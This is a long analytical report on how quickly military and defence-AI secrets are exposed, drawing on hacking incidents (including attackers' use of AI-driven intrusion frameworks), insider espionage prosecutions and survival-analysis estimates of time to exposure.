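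Intruders now explicitly seek information about AI. In June 2026 Google reported that a group linked to China had stolen data from academic, medical and military research institutions in the United States and Canada between September 2023 and November 2025. According to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, the group sought information on topics including artificial intelligence, unmanned vehicles and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. It broke in through REDCap, a program that research organisations use for surveys and databases, and stole passwords. It then made the victims' email systems forward any message containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account.

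This method finds research early, because scientists discuss a project by email long before a finished design exists. It is poorly suited to stealing model weights or large datasets, which people rarely email. Google did not name the institutions or publish a list of what they lost. The searches are evidence of what the group wanted, but no published evidence yet shows that it obtained a model.

The war in Ukraine has drawn similar attention to drones. Google's February 2026 report on the defence industry describes a Russian espionage group that had used hundreds of internet domains imitating defence contractors, from Britain to South Korea, since January 2025. According to El Periódico de Aragón's *Google alerta del aumento de ciberataques de Rusia y China* (2026), the main aim was to steal drones' routes and algorithms. The newspaper does not explain "algorithms", which might mean anything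 from navigation code to a trained vision model. Google ranked China as the most active state by volume over the preceding two years. One Chinese group had emailed current and former employees of large aerospace contractors at their personal accounts, which company security staff cannot monitor.

Some intruders target the contracting process. In 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, confirmed an incident on the unclassified website where companies pitch technology to intelligence agencies. iTnews' *US spy satellite agency says law enforcement probing 'incident'* recounts how the Washington Times alleged that hackers had taken companies' intellectual property and probably details of technologies used in CIA operations. The office would not comment further. A proposal on such a site may describe a system before anyone has built it, so a theft there could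 happen before a programme starts.

### Aerospace firms and US agencies in 2026

By 2026 some hackers were using AI models for much of their routine work. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that Chinese-speaking attackers had used Cairn, a free program that lets a language model plan and run an intrusion one step at a time. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Three of the targets worked in defence or defence policy. The attackers often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal. They gained access or took data at ten of the 19 organisations.

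The known military loss was limited to about 500 user records, some with military and government email addresses, exposed by an open registration page linked to a defence-policy programme. The researchers judged with moderate confidence that the operation was probably Chinese intelligence collection, and believed that one person or a small team had run all of it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on 16 November that Google had seen Cairn used against the American aerospace sector. News accounts differ slightly. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, refers to activity "targeting an aerospace organization", while Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, refers to organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion,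 Google says*, calls it an intrusion. None of the coverage names a victim, an aircraft or a stolen file. So far, the reports are evidence only that the tools have reached the industry.

Another such program, Artex, spread faster. The security company CrowdStrike said that a Chinese-linked group had begun using it on 17 October and had targeted more than 200 organisations, including American defence organisations, in less than a fortnight. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the attackers demonstrably went further at nine of them, by installing a back door or exploring the network. A person directed the work in Mandarin. Microsoft found that in several attacks a different group took less than three hours from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access to the target's cloud systems.

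The weaknesses are much the same as in the Australian case. Matthews reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and at greater scale. For a weapons programme, the change probably matters most at the bottom of the supply chain. A 50-person firm was once too obscure to be worth a week of an operator's time, but that changes when one operator can work on 19 targets in a fortnight.

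In August the FBI disabled tools that a China-linked group had used to target the networks of NASA, the Energy Department, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, among others, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*. On 24 November The New York Times reported a breach at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to Volz, Pager and Barnes in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, the intruders had entered a system for analysing public material such as social media, satellite images and data for sale.

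The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose labelling work feeds Project Maven, was among the agencies affected, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). There are no reports that the intruders reached Maven or its imagery. An official at the Director's office said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". The Associated Press's anonymous source also said the breach involved no classified information.

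It is less clear whether any data left the system. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that the attackers took files, but IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* notes that officials had not disclosed whether anyone copied data. The break-in reportedly happened several weeks before it was made public. Even when such a system holds only public material, analysts' searches can reveal what their agencies are looking for.

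A week later, American officials told The New York Times that they were more confident that hackers linked to China were behind the CIA breach. They also suspected China-linked hackers of recent intrusions into an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department. A Greek account of that story, Dnews' *NYT*, describes some of the networks as secret. That is probably a loose translation of "sensitive", since every official quoted on the CIA breach said it was on an unclassified system. The Greek account also says the breaches may have been very shallow.

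The official statements are plausible because the agencies generally keep classified systems off the internet, while a tool that collects public material needs to be online. But the statements came from the victims, within weeks. In 2009 officials offered similar reassurance about the F-35's sensors, and six years later the NSA's slides made that reassurance look too optimistic.

### Thefts from Russian and Chinese developers

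The cases above are mostly American because American companies, courts and newspapers disclose more. Russian and Chinese developers lose data too, although there is little reliable evidence of it.

The best-supported case is the breach of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a missile design bureau near Moscow that developed the Zircon hypersonic missile. In August 2023 Reuters and researchers at the security company SentinelOne reported that North Korean hackers had broken into the bureau's systems in late 2021. Its staff noticed the intrusion in May 2022. The researchers learned of it because an employee investigating the break-in uploaded evidence to a site used by security specialists and accidentally included a large batch of the company's internal emails. The hackers could read email and move between networks, but Reuters could not establish whether they had taken any design data.

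In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina offered for sale more than 10 petabytes of data that it claimed came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China. The centre rents computing power to more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. Yee (2026) reported for CNN, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, that samples of the data included documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. CNN could not verify where the data came from. Several specialists who looked at the samples thought they were genuine, and Dakota Cary of SentinelOne said they were exactly what he would expect from such a centre.

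According to Geo News' *China supercomputer hacked* (2026), the alleged hacker claimed to have entered through a compromised remote-access connection and spread the copying across many servers over six months. China has not confirmed any of this. The specialists saw only samples, so the 10-petabyte total is the claim of a seller who wants hundreds of thousands of dollars and has reason to exaggerate.

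If the samples are real, they include some very recent work. Фокус's *Кібератака на Китай*, a Ukrainian report, mentions radar test results, a 2025 test report on concrete-piercing munitions, and simulated strikes on launchers for the American HIMARS rocket system. Some documents carried a ten-year secrecy marking. A report written in 2025 and on sale by early 2026 would have stayed secret for little more than a year at most, and perhaps only weeks. Very few other cases allow even this rough an estimate for a single document.

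The centre is also the closest parallel to how developers train military AI. Many organisations brought their data to one shared machine because few needed a supercomputer of their own. A cloud provider that trains models for several defence customers also collects valuable data in one place, and one break-in could expose all of it.

### The dates side by side

The weapons still in development entered service, or were due to, between about two years (Sea Dragon's missile) and about eight years (the F-35) after the known theft. The C-17 and F-22 were already in service when Su's group took the files. No dates are given for the stolen files in any of the American or Australian cases, so the time since a programme began is only a rough upper limit on their age.

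Break-ins usually became public long afterwards. The shortest delay for a weapons programme was about four months, for Sea Dragon, and that theft came out only because officials talked to reporters. The Australian break-in was disclosed after 15 months, and the complaint against Su was unsealed about four years after the C-17 theft.

In the table, a programme's start date is the date of its main development contract or, for Sea Dragon, of its first known funding. A dash means that no weapon corresponds to the entry or no date is public.

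| Target | Programme start | Theft or break-in | Discovery | Public disclosure | Entry into service | Network breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, first reported thefts | 2001 | 2007 or earlier, into 2008 | By 2008 | April 2009 | July 2015 | Networks of two or three contractors |
| C-17 (Su Bin) | 1981 | About 2009–2010 | By mid-2014 | July 2014 | January 1995 | Boeing's company network |
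| F-22 (Su Bin) | 1991 | Between 2008 and 2014 | By mid-2014 | July 2014 | December 2005 | Contractor network |
| F-35 flight-test data (Su Bin) | 2001 | Between 2008 and 2014 | By mid-2014 | July 2014 | July 2015 | Contractor network |
| Defense Science Board's list | Various | Undated | By January 2013 | May 2013 | Some long before, some after | Not given |
| F-35, P-8 and other data, Australia | 2001 (F-35) | From July 2016 | November 2016 | October 2017 | July 2015 (F-35) | Ordinary network of a 50-person subcontractor |
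| Sea Dragon | By late 2015 | January–February 2018 | By June 2018 | June 2018 | Missile planned for 2020 | Contractor's unclassified network |
| NPO Mashinostroyeniya (data theft unproven) | — | Late 2021 to May 2022 | May 2022 | August 2023 | — | Company email and internal network |
| US and Canadian research institutions | — | September 2023 to November 2025 | By June 2026 | June 2026 | — | Survey servers, then email |
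| Tianjin supercomputing centre (alleged) | — | About six months, dates unknown | — | February 2026 | — | Shared computing centre |
| US aerospace sector (no known data loss) | — | 2026 | By November 2026 | November 2026 | — | Not disclosed |
| US intelligence agencies | — | Autumn 2026 | By November 2026 | November 2026 | — | Unclassified system with internet access |

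## What insiders took and how long they went unnoticed

Most of the hackers in the known cases got no further than a contractor's ordinary network. An insider starts with a pass and a password, often has a security clearance, and may have written part of the design. The public record on insiders is also better, because police can arrest them at an airport and prosecutors then have to produce evidence, while most foreign hackers are never tried.

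Court papers usually give the dates of the first known theft and the arrest. The interval between them shows the minimum time an owner went on treating a design as secret after losing it, not the time to exposure.

### Two engineers in California

On 28 October 2005 American agents stopped the brother and sister-in-law of Chi Mak at Los Angeles airport and found a CD in their luggage. Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon, a firm that builds electrical systems for US Navy ships and submarines. *USA v. Chi Mak* (Judge Smith, 2012) describes three encrypted files on the disc among several innocuous ones. The encrypted files included work on Quiet Electric Drive, a project to reduce the noise that makes submarines detectable.

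People in China had sent Mak lists of the information they wanted and told him to attend seminars and copy what he learned onto discs, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008). The narrower case that went to the jury concerned two documents Mak had written himself, on the quiet drive and on power switches, and the jurors had to decide whether their contents were already public. They convicted him in 2007 of trying to export both without a licence and of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

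An FBI agent wrote in court papers that Mak had admitted passing information to China for years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy case patterns the Chinese style of espionage*. Nobody has established what he sent before 2005, and the sentencing judge wrote that the full damage would never be known.

The Mak investigation led agents to Dongfan Chung, whose contact details were in Mak's address books. Chung had spent most of his career at Rockwell and later Boeing, calculating the stresses on the front of the space shuttle. At Mak's house, agents also found a 1987 letter to Chung from Gu Weihao, an official in China's aviation industry, recommending Mak as a safe channel for information. Mak was therefore probably a courier 18 years before his arrest.

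Agents searched Chung's rubbish and found Boeing documents between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. In September 2006 they searched his home and found more than 300,000 pages from Boeing and Rockwell, about 250,000 of them in binders under the house. The papers covered the shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did it take so long to catch spy for China?* counted 27 years before the FBI caught on to Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer. That count starts in 1979, the year to which the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009) dates the first "tasking" letters. The appeal judge, Graber (2011), described a less serious beginning in *USA v. Dongfan Chung*. The 1979 letter was one that Chung wrote to a Chinese professor, and with it he sent course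 materials, a book and some magazine articles. Requests for aircraft data appear in 1985, when a Chinese official asked about the structure of aircraft and armed helicopters and their fatigue life, which is how long a part can bear repeated stress before it cracks. From 1985, it was about 21 years until the search and more than 22 until Chung's arrest in February 2008.

The 300,000 pages are also a poor measure of what China received. Chung wrote in one letter that he had sent 27 manuals, and he attached a list of 24 on the structure of the B-1 bomber. The letter is undated but, like the others, is probably from the mid-1980s, about when the B-1B entered service. Of the papers in his home, prosecutors charged only six as trade secrets, four on a shuttle antenna and two on the Delta IV.

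In 2002 and 2003 Chung had also downloaded more than 700 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database. He covered user names, dates or other details on many of them with correction fluid, and spent weeks indexing them. He travelled to China in both years, but Graber noted that no direct evidence showed he had delivered any of these documents there. Chung said he had planned to write a book. The trial judge did not believe him and sentenced him to 188 months in prison.

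### Engineers looking for work

Mozaffar Khazaee, a dual citizen of Iran and the United States, worked on jet engines for three American defence contractors between 2001 and 2013. From late 2009 he emailed F-35 material to a contact in Iran and told the contact to delete everything after downloading it, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Connecticut Resident Sentenced to Over Eight Years in Prison*. In November 2013 he tried to ship a container of manuals, test results and drawings to Iran. Agents arrested him at Newark airport in January 2014 as he was about to leave with more documents and nearly $60,000 in cash.

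Khazaee collected about 50,000 pages in all on the engines of the F-35, the F-22, the V-22, the C-130J and the Global Hawk drone. Experts from the US Air Force and the contractors estimated that the material would have advanced Iranian turbine research by ten years or more and saved Iran one to two billion dollars. That estimate covers everything he collected, including what was in the container and the luggage, which the authorities seized. Iran received some of the emailed documents, and nobody has published an estimate for those alone.

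At his sentencing, Khazaee said he had only been applying for a job, according to Ynet's *Man who sent details on US jets to Iran sentenced*. His explanation is consistent with the application letters investigators found, which he wrote to several Iranian state universities from 2009 to 2013. His reasons mattered little to the charge of unlawful export, to which he had pleaded guilty.

Yu Long's application for a job in China led him to steal documents from his employer. Long, a Chinese citizen, worked from 2008 to 2014 at the research centre of United Technologies, whose subsidiary Pratt & Whitney makes the engines of the F-22 and the F-35. In December 2013 he agreed in principle to join a state research institute in Shenyang. A director and a recruiter there asked him for documents from his work to support his application, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Admits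 to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents From United Technologies*.

On 24 December Long emailed the institute several documents, including one with the cover page of an export-controlled presentation that his employer had dated 30 September 2011. He moved to China the following June with a company hard drive he should have returned. The drive held the full presentation, which someone opened in China on 12 August 2014, when it was a little under three years old. It is one of the few stolen documents in these cases whose age is known. The evidence does not show whether anyone but Long read it there.

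Customs officers questioned Long when he came back to the United States that August, and found a nearly complete application to another Chinese aerospace centre. In November they searched his bags as he left again and found documents belonging to Rolls-Royce, where he had never worked. Rolls-Royce had shared the data with a group of engine makers that the Air Force had brought together to reduce the cost of certain metals, and Long had printed it at his own employer. His hard drive also held files from United Technologies projects he had no part in. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal trade secrets and to unlawful export.

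### A designer who took his knowledge abroad

Noshir Gowadia worked on the B-2 stealth bomber at its manufacturer, Northrop, until 1986, helping to develop the propulsion system and the features that make the aircraft hard to detect. He continued to do classified work as a government contractor until his clearance ended in 1997. Between July 2003 and June 2005 he made six trips to China, where he designed an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect by its heat, and helped test it and analyse the results. China paid him at least $110,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*. Prosecutors said he needed the money for a $15,000-a-month mortgage on a house overlooking the ocean, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011).

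Gowadia could do this without smuggling out drawings. Much of what he knew about the B-2 was 17 years old when he first went to China, but it was still worth paying for. He had the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli expect a thief of documents to lack. By hiring him, China got an answer to its own design problem without having to interpret someone else's files.

His lawyers argued that he had given China only unclassified information, but the jury convicted him on 14 of 17 counts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii lists acquittals on the other three. The convictions include passing on the range at which a heat-seeking missile can lock on to the B-2, which would directly help anyone planning to shoot one down.

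Noshir Gowadia's offers to foreign governments began in 1995, according to testimony by Robert Mueller, then FBI director, cited in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Jailed Indian Genius Forgotten in the B-2 Bomber's Success Against Iran*. If so, ten years passed before his arrest in October 2005, though the work for China that he was convicted of covers only the last two. He came to investigators' attention because he had marketed his consulting firm aggressively and his advice to clients included classified information, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*.

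### South Korean researchers and visiting engineers

The insider case closest to military AI comes from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, the state laboratory that designs many of the country's weapons. In April 2020 South Korean newspapers reported that investigators suspected about 20 former researchers of taking confidential files when they left. They suspected one man of copying about 680,000 files before he moved to a university. The newspapers said the material included work on drones and artificial intelligence.

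These were suspicions in an open investigation. The figure of 680,000 is hard to interpret because one flight test can produce thousands of small log files, while a trained model may be a single file. The public accounts do not list the contents, so the AI material could have been anything from slides to labelled images and trained model weights.

The arms procurement agency then audited the laboratory and found that most of the research computers lacked software to control the copying of files to external devices. The laboratory therefore had no reliable way to determine what its former staff had taken.

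The other South Korean case involved engineers from Indonesia, a partner in the KF-21 fighter, who were working at the manufacturer, Korea Aerospace Industries. In January 2024 the company's security staff stopped Indonesian engineers who were trying to leave with data about the aircraft on USB drives. Early reports described thousands of documents, but South Korean officials said at that stage that they had found no military secrets among them. Prosecutors closed the case in 2025 without taking the engineers to trial. The fighter had been flying since 2022 but had not yet entered service, so any loss would have come early in its life. What the engineers were entitled to see depended partly on what the two governments had agreed to share.

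### Staff with access to classified or restricted systems

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit. The job came with a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified reports, many about the war in Ukraine, with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. At first he typed them out, and later he posted photographs of the pages.

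Superiors caught Teixeira taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him to stop, and others noticed him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. An Air Force investigation later found that some of them had deliberately failed to report what they knew, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people. The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, a week after news organisations found the documents circulating online. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. He had no foreign employer and was apparently trying to impress his friends, but every government that could read the posts got the information without paying for it.

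Peter Williams held a more senior position, as general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Over about three years from 2022, he copied at least eight software components from the company's restricted network. He sold them to a Russian broker that supplies the Russian government and promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. According to TechCrunch's report on the court papers, he used a portable hard drive, and his account gave him access to almost everything. The company put him in charge of its inquiry into the leak. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

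Nathan Laatsch worked on computers for the Defense Intelligence Agency, in the division that looks for insider threats. In March 2025 he emailed an address he believed belonged to a friendly foreign government and offered classified information, as JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reported. An FBI agent answered, so no foreign government received anything. Laatsch copied material from his screen by hand and hid the notes in his socks and lunchbox. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a Virginia park with nine documents on it, eight of them marked top secret. He sent more than 20 others on 29 May, and agents arrested him the same day.

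Laatsch was cleared for special access programmes. In his first email, he objected to the Trump administration's policies (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). He later asked for citizenship of the other country and said he did not need money, though he was "not opposed to other compensation" (Gokmen, 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*). He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge will sentence him in January 2027.

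The FBI arrested Ian Brinksman on 23 October 2026, and the case against him is unproven. Prosecutors allege that he gave classified reports to a journalist he was dating, who published their contents in an online newsletter. He held a Top Secret clearance and worked for a contractor to a government agency, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). The CIA's director has confirmed that Brinksman provided services to the CIA. His alleged motive, described in an email to a friend, was to help the journalist establish herself, according to JNS's *CIA contractor charged with leaking secrets about Israel to journalist girlfriend*. Prosecutors have not charged her.

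Fakti's *FBI Arrests CIA Contractor for Leaking Secrets on Substack* describes five reports that Brinksman allegedly opened between March and October 2026, none of them related to his work. An article matching the first report appeared the same day. Investigators compared the agency's record of who had opened the reports with visits to the newsletter from its own building. At most six people had visited the page from there, and only Brinksman had opened all five reports and all five articles. The affidavit also relies on badge swipes and phone records, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack*. None of this would have singled him out if the information had gone privately to a foreign service, because there would have been no articles to compare.

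### An approach to employees from outside

Some intelligence services target employees without recruiting them. On 18 November 2026, prosecutors in California announced an indictment of Igor D'iu, a Russian man they accuse of spying on the staff of a technology and defence company that supplies weapons to Ukraine. D'iu had arrived in the United States illegally that summer, and the authorities say his handlers directed him through Telegram. The handlers allegedly sent him to a coffee shop near the company's northern California office to photograph employees' laptop screens, according to the Associated Press article *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026).

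Prosecutors also accuse D'iu of collecting employees' home addresses and following some of them by car. One employee called the police in September after a driver had followed them for nearly 30 miles. Agents arrested D'iu on 30 October and found a notebook in his East Palo Alto home with profiles of staff and their employment histories. He has not stood trial, and the charging documents do not name the company. Nothing in the account suggests that he obtained a design.

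A photographed screen would reveal little by itself, perhaps some code or a supplier's name. The addresses and work histories could be more useful, because an intelligence service needs them to choose whom to bribe, threaten or hack at home. Commercial AI companies have faced similar approaches and thefts, and a former Google engineer was among those convicted.

### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

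Individual cases may be unusual. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), by Katherine Herbig of the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research unit, provides the best long series of cases. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 to 2015, including leaks, illegal exports and economic espionage as well as classic spying. Herbig worked from public sources, so she could not count spies who were never caught or whose cases the authorities handled quietly.

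Their careers varied widely in length. Some volunteers, especially in the 1980s, got no further than a first approach, often because the foreign official they thought they were meeting worked for the FBI. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator, passed secrets to China for about three decades before his arrest in 1985. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for about 16 years while employed at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where Laatsch later worked. An average length would describe hardly any of them. A spy stopped at the first attempt may have exposed nothing, while one who lasted 16 years could have exposed new secrets every year.

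An earlier study in the series, published by Herbig in 2008, covers cases up to 2007. Among those who began spying after 1990, two thirds had volunteered and 80% received no payment. They were more likely than earlier spies to have foreign ties and divided loyalties. That fits Mak, whom the prosecutor quoted as saying "I wanted to help China", according to The New York Sun's *Prosecution*. It fits Gowadia and Williams much less well. The study also found that 37% of the post-1990 group had no security clearance, so vetting for clearances would have missed them.

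The studies cover only Americans, so they leave out Yu Long, Peter Williams (an Australian) and the engineers in South Korea. They would also leave out the staff of a foreign labelling firm or coalition partner working on a defence AI project.

### Insiders and hackers compared

The table gives the time from the first known theft, transfer or offer to the arrest or charge. Mak's starting date is inferred from the 1987 letter, and Gowadia's comes from the FBI director's testimony.

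| Person | First known act | Arrest or charge | Interval | Known quantity | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfan Chung | 1985 | February 2008 | About 22 years | 27 manuals sent by his own account; over 300,000 pages at home | Convicted |
| Chi Mak | By 1987 | October 2005 | About 18 years | Three encrypted files; earlier transfers unknown | Convicted |
| Noshir Gowadia | 1995 | October 2005 | About 10 years | Six working trips to China | Convicted on 14 of 17 counts |
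| Mozaffar Khazaee | Late 2009 | January 2014 | About 4 years | About 50,000 pages, many of them seized | Pleaded guilty |
| Peter Williams | 2022 | October 2025 | About 3 years | At least eight software components | Pleaded guilty |
| Jack Teixeira | 2022 | April 2023 | Over a year at most | Hundreds of documents | Pleaded guilty |
| Yu Long | December 2013 | November 2014 | 11 months | One hard drive, plus printed papers | Pleaded guilty |
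| Ian Brinksman | March 2026 | October 2026 | 7 months | Five reports | Charged only |
| Nathan Laatsch | March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 months | About 30 documents, all to the FBI | Pleaded guilty |

Most of the insiders who were caught sooner had acted in ways that exposed them. Laatsch wrote to strangers, Teixeira posted to a chat group, and Khazaee and Long carried documents through airports. Chung and Mak used a private channel with people they knew and went undetected for about two decades. The recent cases are not evidence that investigators have become faster, because anyone who began in 2015 and goes undetected as long as Chung did won't be caught until the late 2030s.

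Hackers usually take more data than insiders, and take it faster. At about 100 kilobytes per scanned page, Chung's 300,000 pages would come to roughly 30 gigabytes, about what the intruder took from the small Australian subcontractor in a few months. But Chung worked mostly with paper, and an insider with a portable drive can take much more. The South Korean suspect allegedly took 680,000 files, slightly more than the 630,000 that Su Bin's hackers claimed to have taken on the C-17.

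Williams carefully chose eight components, all finished products with a ready buyer. The engineers who took the most were much less selective, although an insider should be able to choose better than a hacker by knowing which files matter. Long had files from projects he never worked on, Khazaee had papers on five aircraft, and Chung kept decades of reports. A job applicant gains by showing breadth, and someone leaving a company for good has only one chance to copy files. Su Bin, who never worked for Boeing, chose his C-17 files more carefully than most of these insiders because he had a directory listing and time to read it.

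Insiders differ from hackers most clearly in the material they can reach, but the difference is smaller for engineers than for IT staff. The documents in the cases against Chung, Mak, Khazaee and Long were mostly trade secrets or export-controlled files, similar to what hackers copied from contractors. Gowadia passed on classified information, but he did so by selling his expertise years after leaving the programme. Teixeira, who maintained networks, and Laatsch, an IT specialist, took material directly from classified systems, as did Brinksman, a systems developer, if the allegations are true. Edward Snowden, who copied the NSA's slides on the F-35, had been a systems administrator.

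Staff in such jobs need broad access to keep a network running, and an air gap doesn't stop them because they already work inside it. Brinksman's duties included moving data between classified and unclassified systems, according to Fakti. Someone has to do the same job whenever the Pentagon copies a commercial model's weights onto a classified network, or takes a retrained vehicle detector off one to load it onto aircraft.

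## Estimating the time to exposure from an incomplete record

The public record includes only the spies and hackers whom somebody noticed. Taylor and Snow (2010) point out that their database of 139 Americans charged with spying during or soon after the Cold War leaves out undetected traitors. Lists of thefts also leave out programmes from which nothing was stolen. These two gaps distort any estimate of the time to exposure in opposite directions.

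### Two opposite errors

Imagine that 100 weapons programmes start in the same year, all with the same constant risk of theft, and that adversaries steal designs from 40 of them within ten years. At that rate, the median time to theft is 13.6 years. Investigators find out about 20 of the thefts. An official who treats the other 80 programmes as safe will conclude that one in five leaks within a decade, which implies a median of about 31 years. A journalist who studies only the 20 known thefts will find that half of them happened within 4.4 years, and may write that secrets last about four years.

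Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, corrects the journalist's error. It counts a programme that is still secret after ten years as having lasted at least ten. If the risk is constant, the annual rate is the number of thefts divided by the total years the programmes spent secret. In this example, 40 thefts in about 783 programme-years gives a rate of 5.1% a year. The method needs a complete list of programmes, including those nobody stole from, and outsiders don't have one. It also doesn't correct the official's error, because it would count the 20 programmes with undetected thefts as still secret.

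A US Senate inquiry gives some idea of how many intrusions an owner can miss. The US Transportation Command relies on private contractors to move troops and equipment around the world. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, hackers broke into those contractors' systems at least 20 times in a single year, and the command knew of two. More than 80 companies were contractually required to report certain incidents to the command, according to Dark Reading's *US Military in the Dark on Cyberattacks Against Contractors*. The FBI and several Pentagon offices knew about some of the attacks but didn't pass the information on. The count of 20 includes only intrusions that somebody detected, so the command may have missed more.

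When detection is this poor, the absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that none occurred. If there is a 50% chance that an adversary has stolen a design, and the owner detects one theft in ten, then detecting no theft lowers that chance only to about 47%. If the owner detects nine thefts in ten, it falls to about 9%.

A programme counted as a well-kept secret can later turn out to have been compromised. In 2000, a list of well-kept secrets could reasonably have included the B-2 bomber, although Noshir Gowadia had reportedly been offering his knowledge of stealth to foreign governments since 1995.

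### Programmes that seem to have held

The F-117 stealth fighter is the usual example of a secret that lasted. Lockheed received the contract in 1978, and the aircraft first flew in June 1981, according to Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)*. It became operational in October 1983. The Pentagon published no details until November 1988, ten years after the contract. By then, the Air Force had 52 of the 59 aircraft it had ordered.

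Even so, the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It’s Been Flying 5 Years* called the aircraft "a poorly kept secret". The Los Angeles Times (1988) also reported that three had crashed by then and that lawsuits had brought some details into the open. In 1986 a model company had started selling a plastic kit of a stealth fighter it called the F-19. The kit had smooth curves, whereas the real aircraft is made of flat panels, so the public knew roughly what the Air Force was doing but had the shape wrong. The kit's errors are little evidence of what Soviet intelligence knew, because it would have kept its findings secret. No well-documented theft of the F-117's design before 1988 has come to light, but for the reasons above that is only modest evidence that none occurred.

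Smaller programmes have stayed secret longer. Tacit Blue, a single stealth test aircraft built by Northrop, flew from 1982 to 1985, and the Air Force kept it hidden until 1996. But a list of such successes is also biased, because it includes only programmes that a government later chose to reveal, and some of the best-kept secrets are presumably still secret.

With so little data, experienced people have reached very different conclusions. *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook on American secrecy rules, quotes the writer Hanson Baldwin's view that "no military secrets can long be kept". It also quotes Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War and thought this contradicted the facts. Bush gave the example of detecting submarines with pulses, which the United States worked on for years and kept secret until it was needed.

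A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970) guessed, in its own word, that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and it advised against relying on the secrecy of vital information for more than one year. It cited no data, but its members included the physicist Edward Teller and several others who had worked on secret projects. Its figures include cases in which an adversary discovers the same thing independently, so the time until a theft should be longer than the time it was estimating.

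### Whether the half-life is falling

Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech who had served on President Obama's review group on surveillance, argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that secrets which might once have lasted 25 years or more were now coming out well before that. He borrowed the term "half-life" from radioactive decay to mean the time by which half of a group of secrets are out.

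In a preview of the paper for the legal website Just Security, he wrote that the internet lets a leaker publish without a newspaper. Newspapers used to hold stories back, as The New York Times did when it delayed its report on warrantless wiretapping from before the 2004 election until December 2005. He added that many people can now pool small observations, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

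Swire's second cause was the workforce. Intelligence agencies now depend on contractors who move from job to job, some of whom list the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn. Many technical staff also distrust secrecy. Nobody Swire met in the intelligence agencies called Edward Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90% of its employees would. The third cause was a change in how agencies spy. They used to listen from outside the Soviet Union, but now they break into the same phones and software that ordinary people use, and their targets are more likely to notice.

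Swire's workforce argument probably applies best to military AI, because the Pentagon now buys models from Silicon Valley companies, and Google's part in Project Maven has already come out through internal emails. His third cause concerns surveillance operations and has little to do with weapon design.

The main weakness is that Swire mostly describes leaks to the public, and an adversary can learn a secret without the public finding out. He acknowledges that Soviet spies passed secrets only to their own side. A Cold War secret could therefore reach Moscow within months but stay out of American newspapers for 30 years. If the Defense Science Board's guess of five years was roughly right in 1970, the half-life that matters for weapons was already short long before the internet. Swire's 25-year figure comes from the rules on when agencies must normally declassify documents, so it reflects how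 long officials wanted secrets to last.

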